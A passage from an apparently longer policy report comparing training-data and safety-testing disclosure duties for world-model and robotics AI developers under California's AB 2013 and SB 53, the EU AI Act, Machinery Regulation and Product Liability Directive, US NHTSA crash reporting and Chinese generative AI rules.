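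The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the law doesn't define "high-level", has no compliance mechanism and contains no protection for trade secrets. A developer can't tell exactly how much detail is enough, but the law itself sets no penalty for giving too little.

xAI sued to block the law in late 2025. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. The company argues, among other things, that information about its data is a trade secret. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the ruling).

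xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July California's attorney general told that court that the statements help consumers choose between models and are therefore commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a group that supports the law, gave later in 2026 as the expected time for an opinion. A victory for xAI could remove the main US legal duty to tell the public anything about a world model's training data.

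### Statements that developers have posted

The early statements contain little detail. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in broad terms and avoided naming individual datasets. The *AB2013 Statement* from Recraft, which makes an image generator, is barely more informative than World Labs' "large diverse corpus". It describes the data as "billions of images and associated text" covering a diverse range of subjects, styles and categories.

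In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released a model trained on text, images, audio and video. Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in its training-data documentation. These companies don't specialise in world models, but their statements show how little a world-model developer could publish if it followed the same practice.

No statement from a world-model specialist is available for comparison. World Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) and Runway's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) don't include one in their sections on user data and ownership. This isn't evidence that either company has broken the law, because a developer may post its statement on any page of its website.

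World Labs' terms allow it to train its models on material that users upload. Paying users can opt out, but only for the future, and free users cannot revoke their permission. Runway's terms give it a perpetual right to train on inputs and outputs. A tester with private scenes would need an exception from these terms.

World Labs' terms, dated January 2026, also prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking". It is unclear whether this covers a factory that measures the model's errors for its own use, so the factory should ask for permission first.

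### SB 53 and the compute thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks from the largest models. It applies to developers that have trained a general-purpose foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report with each new model of that size, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. If a developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, the developer must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

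The costs below use the same rough assumptions about chips as before.

| Training compute | Approximate cost | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | $140,000 | The EU normally treats the model as general-purpose, if it generates language or turns text into images or video |
| 10²⁵ operations | $14 million | The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ operations | $140 million | SB 53 applies to a foundation model |

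Huxiu put the cost of a Chinese training run at roughly 100 million yuan ($14 million), which would buy about 10²⁵ operations at these prices, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. World Labs could have afforded 10²⁶ operations, but that would have cost about a ninth of the $1.23 billion it raised before AMD bought it. SB 53 therefore probably doesn't apply to most specialist world-model companies, though nobody can confirm this while they keep secret how much compute they use.

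AMD's revenue is far above $500 million, but that matters only if World Labs or another part of AMD trains a model above the compute threshold. Google has to publish reports on any language model above the threshold, but the public would still learn nothing from them about a smaller version of Genie.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even a covered developer would therefore not have to report how often its robot makes a minor error, such as dropping a cup.

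### High-risk systems after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The makers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and tell the organisations that use a system how accurate it is and what its limits are. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

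The amendments also moved machinery, including most industrial robots, to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. Medical devices stay under the AI Act itself, so a hospital's lifting robot and a warehouse's carrying robot may fall under different rules even if they use the same world model.

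A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. If the warehouse robot's world model determines when the robot brakes, it clearly qualifies. A model that only plans efficient routes may not qualify, as long as a separate laser scanner stops the robot in time whenever the plan is wrong.

A world model that the maker used only to train the robot is harder to classify. Although it never becomes part of the robot, an error in how it simulates friction can make the robot dangerous. The rules on training data may cover the simulated recordings it produced, but they don't clearly give an authority a reason to examine the world model itself.

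Systems already on the market also get a long grace period. A maker that sells the first unit of a high-risk medical robot in July 2028 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Retraining the robot's world model might count as such a change, and makers and regulators are likely to disagree about how much retraining it takes.

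Vague descriptions can add to a developer's legal duties under these rules. The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 bases a system's intended purpose on the developer's instructions, technical documents and advertising. If these present the system as broadly applicable and don't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will assume that the purpose includes them, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A company that sells a finished system for "robotics and beyond" may therefore take on duties it could have avoided with a narrower description.

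World Labs' terms contain an exclusion of this kind, but its launch posts for Marble and Atlas do not. Users may not do anything that could cause the service, or a system that includes it, to count as high-risk under the AI Act. A looser clause forbids high-risk applications only "without appropriate safeguards". A robot company that read only the launch posts might not expect either restriction.

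### Machinery from January 2027

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to supply every machine they sell in the EU with instructions that describe its intended use and warn against foreseeable misuse. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require developers to give a warehouse using a robot this information. An engineer at the warehouse could use the machine's instructions to check whether the manufacturer intended the robot for wet floors.

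The manufacturer must also compile a technical file with its risk assessment and test results. If a machine's safety depends on sensor data, the file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits, the data used, and how the system was developed and tested. National authorities can demand the file, along with the source code or logic of the safety software. The public and the buyer have no general right to see the file.

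An independent body must examine machines whose safety functions use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this wording covers a model whose weights no longer change once the robot goes on sale.

### Evidence in injury claims

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the warehouse robot drops a box on a worker's foot and the worker presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as event logs and test records. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

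If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The sceptical buyers in the unravelling argument treat silence in much the same way.

A maker that never ran a test has no result to hand over, and a developer that stays silent has the same excuse in Dye's model. The excuse is weaker in court because the Machinery Regulation requires a risk assessment, and because a court must presume a defect if the worker shows that the robot did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of injury.

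The duty covers only evidence that the defendant has at its disposal. If another company owns the simulator used to train the robot, the robot's maker may not hold the simulator's records. The worker could also sue the supplier of a defective component, but a simulator that never became part of the robot may not count as a component. The warehouse can't use the directive, because only individuals can claim compensation under it.

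### US crash reports and Chinese rules

In the US, an order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025 requires manufacturers and operators to report specified crashes of automated vehicles on public roads. NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can claim confidentiality for the description of a crash, the software version and whether the car was within its operating conditions. Tesla used this option to redact its crash descriptions. The order doesn't require companies to publish their mileage or disclose anything about the world models in which they trained their cars, and it doesn't cover warehouse robots.

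China's closest general rule is a set of interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Regulators can require a company that offers such a service to the public to explain its algorithm and the sources, size, types and labelling of its training data. This could apply to a world model that Tencent or Alibaba offers to consumers. The measures exclude systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they normally wouldn't cover the policy that controls a factory robot. China's industry ministry set up a standards committee for embodied AI in 2025, but a technical standard doesn't by itself oblige a developer to publish its test results.

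### The seven items under these laws

The table gives the most each law could require, assuming the law covers the model or machine. An EU court hearing an injury claim could order disclosure of any of the seven items if the defendant holds it and the claim depends on it, so the last column mentions courts only where they matter most.

| Item | Disclosure to the public | Disclosure to an authority, business customer or court |
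|---|---|---|
| Architecture | None, unless the developer wants the EU's open-source exemption | AI Office on request; companies that build on the model; Chinese regulators on request |
| Training data | General summary (EU AI Act); statement on twelve topics (AB 2013) | More detail for the AI Office; type and origin for companies that build on the model; Chinese regulators on request |
| Compute | None | AI Office on request |
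| Weights | None, unless the developer wants the open-source exemption | AI Office can demand access to evaluate a model; an EU court could order access in an injury claim |
| Test method | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments by large developers, above 10²⁶ operations (SB 53) | AI Office on request; machinery authorities, from January 2027; EU courts |
| Intended use | Partial account (AB 2013); intended uses above 10²⁶ operations (SB 53) | Companies that build on the model; buyers of machines, through the instructions |
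| Safety tests | Catastrophic risks only, above 10²⁶ operations (SB 53); crash reports for automated vehicles (NHTSA) | AI Office, for models with systemic risk; machinery authorities, from January 2027; EU courts |
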